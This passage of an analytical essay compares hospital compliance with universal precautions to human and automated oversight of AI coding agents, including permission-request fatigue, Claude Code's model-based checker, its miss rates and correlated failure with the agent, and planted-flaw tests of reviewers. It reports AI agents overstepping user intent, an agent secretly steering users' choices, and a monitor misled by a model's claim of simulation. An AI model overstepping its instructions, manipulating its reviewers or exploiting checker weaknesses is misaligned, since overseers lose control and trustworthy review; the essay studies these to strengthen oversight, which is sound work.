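Staff who saw strong support from managers also had a little over half the odds of being exposed to blood or other fluids that other staff had. But climate, age, sex and education together explained only 14 percent of the variation in compliance.

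None of this shows that a better culture makes people comply. The same people rated both their hospital and their own behaviour on the same form. A careful nurse may notice and value her managers' efforts more than a careless one, and someone who has just had a needle injury may blame the managers. People who want to make a good impression may rate both the hospital and themselves highly. Gershon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their survey whether climate affects compliance or compliance affects how people see the climate.

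Something else could also improve both safety climate and compliance. *Testing the Reliability and Validity of a Measure of Safety Climate* reanalysed answers from 1,746 health workers and found that a better climate went with higher compliance but also with more available equipment. Staff may say that their hospital cares about safety partly because there are gloves within reach. The result for tidiness may also have another explanation, since tidying a ward is unlikely by itself to get nurses to wear goggles, but a crowded and understaffed ward is likely to be both untidy and rushed.

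An experiment would be better evidence than a survey. *Developing a Safety Climate* (Leiter, 2011) compared groups of health workers who took part in a programme to improve safety climate with groups who did not. The only significant difference was that participants rated their safety training higher. However, few people took part and managers encouraged the programme only modestly, so it was a poor test of what happens when managers are visibly committed.

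Kelen's hospital, where compliance rose sharply after the precautions became compulsory, did have committed managers. Under the policy Williams and colleagues describe, supervisors observed staff at least twice a month, counselled those who did not comply, and recorded repeated offences in their performance evaluations. Staff then began to remind one another to take precautions and, except in emergencies, kept unprotected colleagues away from patients. Here the culture seems to have followed enforcement, although nobody measured the culture before and after. An AI company that wants engineers to read what they approve could start by checking whether they do and acting on the results.

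### Checking and trust at AI companies

The most detailed survey of AI company staff is Anthropic's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used its model Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 percent of it. They preferred to hand over tasks that were boring, easy to check or low-stakes.

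Engineers can sort tasks this way and still treat every model as untrusted by default, since they are judging the task and not the model. They break the rule only when they check a risky task less because they have come to trust the model.

Some interviews suggest this was starting to happen. Many people described giving Claude simple tasks at first and harder ones as their confidence grew. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute, trusting that it had considered all the options. Usage records show the same trend. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

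These answers may make the staff look more enthusiastic or more careful than they are, because the survey was not anonymous and Anthropic thought that people with strong opinions about Claude were more likely to respond. Some staff also worried that they were losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude. Engineers who stop reading code may eventually be unable to review it, a problem nurses don't face when they skip gloves.

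Delegation has gone much further since then. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said he had not written any code himself for more than two months (Nolan 2026, in *Fortune*). By November Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code Anthropic merged, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues 2026).

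*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often over the previous year, even on the hardest tasks. Anthropic treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. Much of the fall probably reflects better models, but corrections would also fall if engineers checked less closely. Anthropic's measure of Claude's success has the same weakness, because another Claude model classifies a session as successful based partly on whether the user needed to correct anything.

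An engineer's trust in a model that is usually right is more reasonable than a nurse's trust in a patient who looks well. Months of good code are real evidence that the model is competent, but much weaker evidence about rare misbehaviour. If a model does something seriously wrong in one session in 10,000, an engineer who runs 1,000 sessions has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues quote. If each agent were running one session, about three would be doing something seriously wrong at that rate, even though almost every engineer could truthfully say that the model had never let them down.

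Gershon described something similar in hospitals and called it "optimistic bias". People who face a risk all the time find it hard to keep thinking about it, so they start to believe they are not at risk.

A model can also influence the person who is supposed to check it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by researchers at Anthropic in which each participant worked with an AI agent secretly instructed to favour one option. They chose that option 86 percent of the time. That figure alone does not show how many would have chosen it anyway, but it suggests a person's approval may add little when the model has framed the choice.

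People may not notice this influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students, but the agents mostly denied it. Engineers who say they judge a model's work independently could also be sincerely mistaken.

It is less clear whether people check a model less carefully because it is pleasant to work with. Some of Anthropic's staff liked being able to ask Claude for help without taking up a colleague's time, and several said they now asked it questions they would once have asked colleagues. People may well check a helpful collaborator less, but no published survey of AI company staff seems to have tested this separately from the effect of the model's accuracy.

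Lack of time, the most common excuse in the emergency department, is easier to document. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. An engineer who reads everything carefully therefore holds up the work. Pistillo and colleagues also quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

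Distrust does not guarantee checking either. Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 software developers at other companies. Built In's *96 Percent of Developers Don't Trust AI-Generated Code* reports that 96 percent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. Engineering Leadership's *96% Engineers Don't Fully Trust AI Output, Yet Only 48% Verify It* reports that only 48 percent verified it. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in these results, but the Indian hospital staff showed a similar gap. Among them, 64 percent thought they were at high risk of exposure to HIV, but far fewer wore eye protection.

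Many AI researchers also worry about AI in general. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviews do not show how carefully these researchers check their own agents. The hospital surveys suggest that general worry may not be enough to make them careful when they are busy.

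Companies sometimes use staff opinion as safety evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to them.

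Pistillo and colleagues propose that, for the most important decisions, a company plant flawed proposals among those its AI agents submit and count how many its staff reject. The count would show whether staff were forming their own judgment, which an approval record cannot show.

### The objection from distrust

Some people argue that constantly distrusting AI models is wrong or would backfire. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that if people and capable AI systems each expect the worst of the other, both have reason to strike first. They propose giving such systems basic legal rights, including the rights to hold property and make contracts, so that both sides gain more from cooperating. Their argument comes from game theory rather than from evidence about current models, and it is compatible with routine checks, just as companies that trade with each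 other still audit their accounts.

Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* raises the related possibility that an agent's experience at work changes how faithful it is to the person it works for. If so, companies would have a practical reason to treat agents well. They would also have a reason to keep the safeguards on, because a model that was aligned in testing might not stay aligned.

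The moral version of the objection is harder to answer. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that some safety measures, including constraint, surveillance and deception, would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans or animals. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between keeping AI safe and protecting any interests that AI systems may have. Nobody knows whether current models have such interests. If they do, a uniform rule would burden every model, including the well-behaved ones, whereas a nurse's gloves hardly burden the patient.

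This is a reason to prefer safeguards that would burden a model least, such as keeping records of what it does, but it is not clearly a reason to prefer screening. Alignment tests often put a model in a fake situation and let it believe the situation is real, so a company that relied on them more would probably deceive its models more.

A third worry is that models may learn to be misaligned from text written by people who expect them to be. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues found some support for this by training fairly small language models on different amounts of text about how AI behaves. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. But the experiment varied stories and discussions about AI, not workplace safeguards. A company can tell an agent that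 all actions on a system are recorded without suggesting anything about the agent's character. Published explanations of why the safeguards exist are harder to write without suggesting that models may be misaligned, and future models may be trained on them.

The best reply to all three versions is that applying a rule to everyone accuses no one. When CDC dropped the warning labels on blood samples from known carriers, it removed a mark that had singled those patients out. In the 1995 survey, staff with tolerant attitudes towards people with HIV were more likely to comply than less tolerant staff, so compliance was not a sign of hostility to patients.

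But this reply depends on people applying the rule uniformly. Some of the Indian staff said they avoided protective equipment partly because it might offend patients. Staff in their hospital were much more likely to wear goggles for someone with HIV, so a patient could reasonably take the goggles as a sign of suspicion. The same would be true of checks at an AI company if engineers dropped them for models they liked and kept them for the rest.

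## Fatigue: what repetition does to attention

Staff may follow a new rule carefully at first, then take it less seriously as months pass without harm. People usually call this fatigue, but the word covers three problems. Heavy work may leave staff too tired or rushed to take a precaution they intend to take. They may be habituated, meaning that after hundreds of harmless alerts they barely notice the next one. Or they may have decided, perhaps correctly, that the precaution is not worth the trouble.

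When people stop following a rule, a company needs to know whether they are exhausted or think the rule is pointless, so that it can choose between shortening shifts and explaining the rule again.

### Telling the causes apart

*Habituation to pain* quotes a standard 2009 definition of habituation as a response that weakens because of repetition, not because the senses or muscles are tired. Biologists can test for tiredness directly. In *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations*, researchers repeatedly exposed fruit flies to an odour that makes them jump, until they stopped jumping. They then shook some of the flies hard, which should not help a fly that is too tired to jump. When the exposures had been at least a minute apart, the shaken flies jumped more at the next exposure than flies that had only rested, so tiredness was not the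 cause. With shorter gaps, shaking made little difference, which suggests that those flies were tired.

The equivalent for people would be to interrupt a series of routine alerts with something striking and see whether their attention returns. Other tests would help too, and each cause predicts roughly these results:

| Test | Heavy work | Habituation | Reasoned decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people a rest | Attention improves | Attention improves | No change |
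| Show a striking new kind of alert | Little change | Attention improves | Improves only if the alert seems likelier to matter |
| Tell people that alerts are now more accurate | Little change | Little change at first | Attention improves |
| Look at unrelated precautions | They suffer too | No change | No change |

### Long shifts and crowded isolation wards

*The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015), the largest study of tired staff, followed 4,157 caregivers at 35 hospitals through more than 13.7 million occasions when they should have cleaned their hands. Compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. It fell more when the work was intense or when caregivers had worked more hours in the previous week, and it was higher after longer breaks between shifts. Some of this could be habituation, since longer hours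 also mean more repetition, but tiredness is the simpler explanation.

However, tiredness accounts for only a small part of poor compliance. AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a US government summary of the study, reports average compliance of about 43 percent in the first hour of a shift and 35 percent in the last. Even if compliance had stayed at its first-hour level throughout the shift, staff would have missed more than half of the occasions.

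One study suggests that the extra work of a blanket rule could make compliance fall sharply. Dhar, Marchaim and colleagues (2016), in *Contact Precautions More Is Not Necessarily Better*, observed staff at 11 teaching hospitals in 2009. Contact precautions required staff to clean their hands, put on a gown, put on gloves, take both off when leaving, and clean their hands again. Staff completed all five steps in 28.9 percent of 1,013 observations. The rate was 31.5 percent where no more than 20 percent of patients were under contact precautions, but 6.5 percent where more than 60 percent were. Hand hygiene before putting on the gown and gloves fell from 43.6 to 4.9 percent.

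Dhar and colleagues put the tipping point at 40 percent of patients. According to *Trends in healthcare-associated infections and antimicrobial-resistant organisms among adults*, about 20 percent of adult patients in a 2024 survey of Canadian hospitals were under contact precautions. A typical hospital would therefore be well below the tipping point, but a rule covering every patient would far exceed it.

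But the study does not prove that isolating more patients lowers compliance, because nobody assigned the number of isolated patients at random. A ward with many of them may also have sicker patients, an outbreak or too few nurses. Low compliance could also be the cause, since staff who don't clean their hands spread bacteria, and the hospital then has to isolate more patients. After adjusting for other factors, Dhar and colleagues still found that the odds of missing a step were 6.6 times as high when the burden of isolation was greater. The confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 37.44, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

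One trial, however, shows that compliance need not collapse when a precaution covers everyone. It compared wearing gloves and gowns for every patient with the usual practice in 20 intensive care units. *Strategies to prevent methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus transmission and infection in acute-care hospitals* reports that staff who wore them for every patient cleaned their hands on leaving a room 78.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent under the usual practice. Coordinators at each site monitored compliance, as Kett, Morgan and colleagues (2013) describe in *Compliance with the implementation of an ICU cluster-randomized trial*, so the result may not hold in hospitals that monitor it less closely.

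Staff may also skip a step because they think it is useless. Cleaning their hands before putting on gloves may be one such step, since earlier studies had found that it made no difference to how clean the gloves were. *Direct Gloving vs Hand Hygiene Before Donning Gloves* (Thom, Rock and colleagues, 2023) first reports that 47 percent of staff observed entering the rooms of patients under contact precautions put on gloves without cleaning their hands. The study then randomly assigned 13 hospital units either to keep the step or to drop it. In units that dropped it, staff wore gloves 87 percent of the time, and 7 percent of the time they neither wore gloves nor cleaned their hands. In units that kept it, those figures were 67 percent and 18 percent.

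We cannot tell from the trial whether a reasoned decision or heavy work explains the result, because dropping the step also saved time, about 32 to 46 seconds in earlier studies. The step also wasn't useless everywhere. In the emergency department that dropped it, 13 percent of gloves carried potentially harmful bacteria, compared with 1 percent in the one that kept it. An AI company that drops a tedious check may get better compliance with the remaining checks, but it should first find out what the check was catching.

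### Alarms that are nearly always harmless

Alarms from bedside monitors are a closer match for an AI agent's permission requests, because nearly all the alarms are harmless. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, researchers filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital. On the general ward, only 1 percent of the alarms about a patient's condition called for any action. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how long nurses outside the room took to respond to a potentially critical alarm. The estimate was 7.7 minutes if the patient's monitor had given fewer than 30 harmless alarms in the previous two hours, and 15.6 minutes if it had given 80 or more.

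Judging by the raw figures, the nurses seem to have answered some alarms as usual and disregarded others, rather than slowing down on all of them. After 80 or more harmless alarms, the median response was slightly faster than after fewer than 30 (8.3 against 9.8 minutes), but a quarter of alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour.

The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. The same group then filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children, whose monitors gave 11,745 alarms, only 50 of which needed action. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that recent harmless alarms no longer made a difference to response times once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to potentially lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to respond to other alarms. They responded about twice as fast when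 the patient's earlier alarms had needed action. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the nurses responded to the alarms that mattered in under a minute on average.

The researchers think that nurses were judging how likely each alarm was to be serious. This is closer to a reasoned decision than to habituation, and it seems to have worked, although 50 alarms are too few to show how often nurses would miss an important one. Nurses also know their patients, while an engineer who sees a single command may have much less information.

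Nurses and doctors also respond selectively when the monitor grades alarms by severity. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to high-severity alarms by one second.

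Computer alerts leave a fuller record of how people respond. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed almost 1.6 million alerts that 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City received over three and a half years. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and the rest warned of drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

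Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10 percent less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients or visits they had in a year made no difference, so workload does not seem to have been the cause, although annual totals are a poor measure of how rushed someone was on a given day.

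Ancker and colleagues also looked for a gradual loss of attention to six newly introduced reminders. Only the reminder for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a fall, and more patients will already have had that vaccine elsewhere as the season goes on. But they cite a study in which doctors' response to alerts to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

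If the 30 percent drop is causal, adding reminders can soon reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose clinicians get three reminders per visit and accept 20 percent of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, they would accept 14 percent, or 0.56 per visit. However, the estimate comes from comparing clinicians who may differ in other ways, and nobody checked whether they were right to dismiss the reminders. When clinicians had dismissed a reminder once, they dismissed its repeats 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 51.9 percent when they had accepted the first one. Many may have dismissed the repeats because they remembered their reason for dismissing the first.

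A participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described the same attitude to a hospital's useless alerts: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". This person might rely on better alerts, but would not rely on the current ones even when rested.

### Permission requests in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people review these requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding project set up for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command.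 That command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. The check caught 800 commands that the testers missed, and the testers caught 6 that the check missed. Together they would have caught 943, so adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

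Testers also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This looks like habituation, but testers who had seen 50 requests had also been working longer, so tiredness could explain part of the fall. Repetition during the session cannot be the main problem, because testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work. They may also have reasonably decided that a command could do no real damage in a test project.

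Anthropic also reported that in ordinary use, users approve 97 percent of permission requests, up from the 93 percent it reported earlier in the year. A user who read every request closely would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless, so the high rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they are willing to say no. But people can reject a plan because they want something else, without noticing any danger in it.

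The settings people choose are better evidence of a deliberate decision. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets Claude run some shell commands without asking, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. These users noticed the requests and got rid of them, whereas someone who had stopped noticing would have kept approving them. They may have found the requests useless or just too much work, and the settings do not show which.

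Bypassing the checks reduces coverage, and careless approval reduces compliance. If a quarter of sessions have no approval requests and people catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in the rest, human approval stops about 10 percent overall, assuming dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions. By the earlier inequality, a blanket rule with 13.6 percent compliance would beat targeting with 80 percent compliance only if the alignment test's sensitivity were below 17 percent.

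The experiment probably makes people look worse than they would be at a real company. The project was artificial, and the testers weren't risking their own code or letting down colleagues. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Even if the true detection rate for engineers working on their own systems is well above 13.6 percent, human approval could still be a weak safeguard.

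Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users had chosen between the two modes themselves, and the two groups may have given Claude different tasks. The sessions were also graded by a model. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are much more careful with their own work.

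### Automating the routine check

These results suggest letting software do the routine checking and asking people about only a few important decisions. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't check actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. A second Claude model checks everything else. It first makes a quick judgment that errs towards blocking, then thinks more carefully about anything it would block. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to do the task. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user starts approving actions instead.

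Auto mode also sets aside the broadest rules users have written to avoid permission requests. As with a self-sheathing needle, coverage therefore depends less on each user's habits. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for its own staff. It reports that the check stopped an agent from shutting down work on about two thousand parts of a computing cluster.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from the company's ordinary work and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent. It could also be higher, because the sample included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and so left out any that nobody noticed.

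Anthropic could have missed fewer overreaching actions by accepting more false alarms. The quick first judgment alone missed only 6.6 percent of them but would have blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, about twenty times as many as the full check. If a company sent all those false alarms to its engineers, the repetition would soon wear down their attention again.

With the full check, people could have far fewer requests to read. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, then at the March error rates the check would block about 8 of those and about 40 harmless ones. Someone who reviewed only the blocked actions would see about 48 requests instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand. The hospital studies suggest that people pay much more attention to alerts like these. But nobody would review the roughly two dangerous actions the check allowed.

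In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the checker might take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what the request meant. The 1,053-tester experiment probably understates what people can contribute, because its commands were clearly dangerous and so did not test this kind of mistake. People may help most by approving a plan that lists in advance what the agent may delete or overwrite.

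Anthropic said in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review those changes themselves. A company can treat every model as untrusted by default and still sort tasks by their stakes, but it needs to decide beforehand which tasks are high-stakes, or people will make exceptions whenever they are busy.

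### Using one model to check another

An automated check that covers every agent, whichever model runs it, applies the rule to the agents. But the checker is also a model, which in March was Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a company relaxes its other safeguards because the checker did well in tests, it is trusting a model in the way the rule forbids.

This exception is less dangerous than trusting an agent outright. The checker can only allow or block actions, so a misaligned checker does serious harm mainly when an agent also tries something dangerous. Suppose the checker and the agent each have a 1.6 percent chance of being misaligned, as in the earlier example. The chance that both are misaligned is about 1 in 4,000 if their faults are independent, and 1.6 percent if they always share the same faults. Models from one developer may share much of their training, so the true figure is probably somewhere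 in between.

Anthropic has reduced one source of shared mistakes by showing the checker the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. The checker therefore cannot take its view of the situation from those explanations, as another Anthropic monitor did when Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

The published error rates are still weak evidence of how well the check would catch an agent pursuing its own aims. Anthropic designed the check mainly for honest mistakes and for agents that overstep their instructions, because it had real examples of both. Apollo Research later tested it on artificial cases made more malicious on purpose, and the check's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that this figure does not apply to real use.

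To stay closer to the rule, a company would have to treat the checker as another model that might be misaligned. It could regularly insert commands it knows are dangerous and count how many the checker blocks, much as Pistillo and colleagues propose for staff. A second checker from a different developer would be less likely to have the same faults. The company would also need to keep its limits on what agents can reach, because those limits still work when the agent and the checker are wrong in the same way.

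## Clinical trials of universal against targeted precautions

Most of the hospital evidence so far compares places or periods that also differed in other ways. Trials that assign policies at random can largely avoid this problem. Hospitals have run such trials on antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and these give the best controlled evidence on whether to treat everyone or screen first.

The trials mainly target MRSA (methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*), which many people carry harmlessly in the nose or on the skin but can cause dangerous infections in very ill patients. Some trials also cover VRE (vancomycin-resistant enterococci), which live in the gut. Hospitals can find carriers with a swab, and enough patients pick up these bacteria in intensive care for a trial to detect a difference between policies. The trials assign whole units or hospitals to a policy because bacteria spread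 between patients who share a ward.

### Why no such trial exists for HIV or AI

By 2001 the US had documented only 57 cases of health workers catching HIV at work, according to the Center for HIV Law and Policy's *Occupationally Acquired Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) Infection* (2013). Reporting was voluntary, so the true number was probably higher. But a trial would need about 70 infections to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a precaution halved the risk, and the whole country had recorded fewer than that in two decades.

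Hepatitis B would have been easier to study than HIV because a needle injury is more likely to transmit it. *Risk and Management of Blood-Borne Infections in Health Care Workers* (Beltrami, Williams et al., 2000) puts the risk of infection from a needle injury involving infected blood at 6 to 30 percent for hepatitis B and about 0.3 percent for HIV. But few hospitals could have justified telling staff to go without gloves, and from 1992 the OSHA rule would have forbidden it.

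Policymakers therefore had to rely on other arguments. In *Preventing HIV Transmission in Health Care Settings* (1992), the National Commission on AIDS preferred universal precautions to compulsory HIV tests for health workers, partly because a recently infected surgeon could test negative, which might create a false sense of security.

No AI company seems to have published a trial of the two policies either. A company runs only a few frontier models, so it cannot assign hundreds of them to each policy, and serious incidents are too rare to compare. It could instead assign teams of engineers to each policy and count how many planted dangerous commands each team stops, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. That would test the people and the checks, but not how a misaligned model would respond to them.

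### Decolonising every patient

*Targeted versus Universal Decolonization to Prevent ICU Infection* (Huang, Septimus and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of REDUCE MRSA, the largest of the three main trials. The trial covered 74,256 patients in 74 intensive care units at 43 US hospitals over 18 months. One group of hospitals screened patients for MRSA and isolated the carriers. The second group did the same and also decolonised the carriers with five days of antibiotic ointment in the nose and daily washing with cloths containing chlorhexidine, an antiseptic. The third group stopped screening and decolonised everyone, continuing the daily washing for the whole stay.

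The table compares each group's infection rates with its own rates in an earlier 12-month period. A ratio of 0.63 means a 37 percent fall, and the brackets contain the 95 percent confidence interval.

| Policy | MRSA in samples taken for patients' care | Bloodstream infections of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Screening and isolation | 0.92 (0.77 to 1.10) | 0.99 (0.84 to 1.16) |
| Targeted decolonisation | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.89) | 0.78 (0.66 to 0.91) |
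| Universal decolonisation | 0.63 (0.52 to 0.75) | 0.56 (0.49 to 0.65) |

Universal decolonisation did significantly better than screening and isolation on both measures. It clearly beat targeted decolonisation only on bloodstream infections, and the difference between the two on MRSA could be due to chance. Differences among the three policies in bloodstream infections caused by MRSA could also be due to chance, because these infections were so rare.

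The trial therefore gives only weak evidence that targeting failed because it missed MRSA carriers. Treating everyone had a clearer advantage against infections that nobody had screened for, since chlorhexidine kills many kinds of microbe. In an editorial quoted in CIDRAP's *Large study finds no need for ICU MRSA screening*, Edmond and Wenzel argued that broad measures like this control "not only the pathogens of today but those of tomorrow as well".

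Even the bloodstream result has a weakness. By chance, the universal group included three of the four hospitals that did transplants. Its rate fell from 6.1 infections per 1,000 patient-days to 3.6, while the targeted group's fell from 4.8 to 3.7. Fewer infections with ordinary skin bacteria accounted for more than half of the universal group's fall. A group that starts with an unusually high infection rate may improve partly without any intervention. Huang and colleagues reply that they compared each hospital with its own past, and that adjusting for patients' other illnesses made almost no difference. This addresses the concern about sicker patients better than the possibility that the first year was unusually bad.

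Average compliance was high under both policies. In the targeted group, 89 percent of carriers received the chlorhexidine washing, compared with 81 percent of all patients in the universal group. At these rates, the inequality from the decision analysis favours the universal policy unless screening catches more than about 91 percent of carriers in time. Screening results took until the next day, and some patients left before theirs arrived. Some hospitals had poor compliance, though. In one hospital in the universal group, only 41 percent of patients received the nasal ointment.

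Side effects were slight, with seven cases of mild itching or rash. The larger worry is that heavy use of the ointment and the antiseptic could breed resistant bacteria. *Patient Isolation Precautions* points out that the trial did not study resistance to the ointment.

"Universal" treatment here covered only patients in intensive care. Healio's *Universal decolonization most effective at reducing MRSA rates in ICUs* (2013) reports that Huang described the choice as one between tailoring precautions to a particular microbe and giving a whole high-risk group special treatment. A later trial, ABATE Infection, tried the same treatment on ordinary wards in 53 hospitals, with about 340,000 patients during the intervention. *Universal vs Targeted Chlorhexidine Bathing and Nasal Decolonization in Hospitalized Patients* reports that this trial found no significant effect overall, and a benefit only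 in a subgroup that the researchers singled out afterwards.

### Gloves and gowns for every patient

Harris, Pineles and colleagues tested a more laborious universal rule in *Universal glove and gown use and acquisition of antibiotic-resistant bacteria* (2013). In half of 20 intensive care units, staff had to put on gloves and a gown whenever they entered any patient's room. In the other units, staff did this only for patients with known resistant bacteria or another standard reason for isolation. Staff swabbed the trial's 26,180 patients on arrival and departure.

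New cases of MRSA or VRE fell from 21.4 to 16.9 per 1,000 patient-days under the blanket rule and from 19.0 to 16.3 under usual care. The blanket rule's extra reduction was 1.7 cases, with a confidence interval from 6.2 fewer to 2.7 more, which includes both a worthwhile benefit and a small harm. For MRSA alone, the extra reduction was 3.0 cases (0.4 to 5.6), but this was a secondary result that only just reached significance, and Harris and colleagues say it needs replication.

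*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* counts the trial as a "reversal" of wearing gloves and gowns for every patient. That seems too strong for such an uncertain result. The trial did not show that universal use was better than targeted use, or that the two were equally good.

The failure is hard to blame on careless staff. Observers found 86 percent compliance over 1,242 half-hour sessions, according to Kett and colleagues.

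Under the blanket rule, staff entered each room 4.28 times an hour, compared with 5.24 under usual care, about 18 percent less often. Fewer visits could mean neglect, but these patients had slightly fewer adverse events, a difference that could be due to chance. Some observational studies had linked isolation to depression, anxiety and falls. Bearman, Harris and Tacconelli (2023), in *Contact precautions for the control of endemic pathogens*, object that most of those studies did not account for how ill the isolated patients were. The trial is better evidence, but it took place in intensive care, where patients get close attention anyway. An 18 percent cut in visits might matter more on an ordinary ward.

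Wearing gloves can also lead staff to clean their hands less. *Pathogenesis-Targeted Preventive Strategies for Multidrug Resistant Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia* describes a 2007 study in which staff wore gloves for every patient, but hand hygiene fell and infections rose. Three years later, the same group tested universal gloving again, using gloves that moisturised the skin, after a hospital-wide hand hygiene campaign. Hand hygiene improved, and infections from medical devices did not rise. In the trial by Harris and colleagues, staff cleaned their hands more often on leaving a room, so the decline in hand hygiene seems avoidable.

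### More screening and more barriers

STAR*ICU, a trial that Huskins and colleagues published in 2011, tested whether hospitals could do better by screening more thoroughly. All 18 intensive care units swabbed their patients for MRSA and VRE, but only ten received the results. Staff in those ten wore gloves and gowns for carriers, and gloves for everyone else until a test came back negative. The other eight units carried on as before.

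Over six months and about 9,100 admissions, patients in the typical intervention unit were under some barrier precaution on 92 percent of days, compared with 38 percent in the other units. Yet the intervention units had 40.4 new cases per 1,000 patient-days at risk and the others had 35.6, a difference that could be due to chance. According to *Stricter Barrier Precautions Fail to Lower Incidence of Disease-Resistant Infection* (Melton, 2011), the investigators said that hospitals would probably need more than screening, strict hygiene and barriers to stop the spread.

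Poor compliance may be part of the reason. Observers in patients' rooms found that staff wore gloves for 82 percent of contacts with known carriers and gowns for 77 percent, and cleaned their hands after 69 percent. With patients who needed only gloves, staff wore them for 72 percent of contacts and cleaned their hands after 62 percent.

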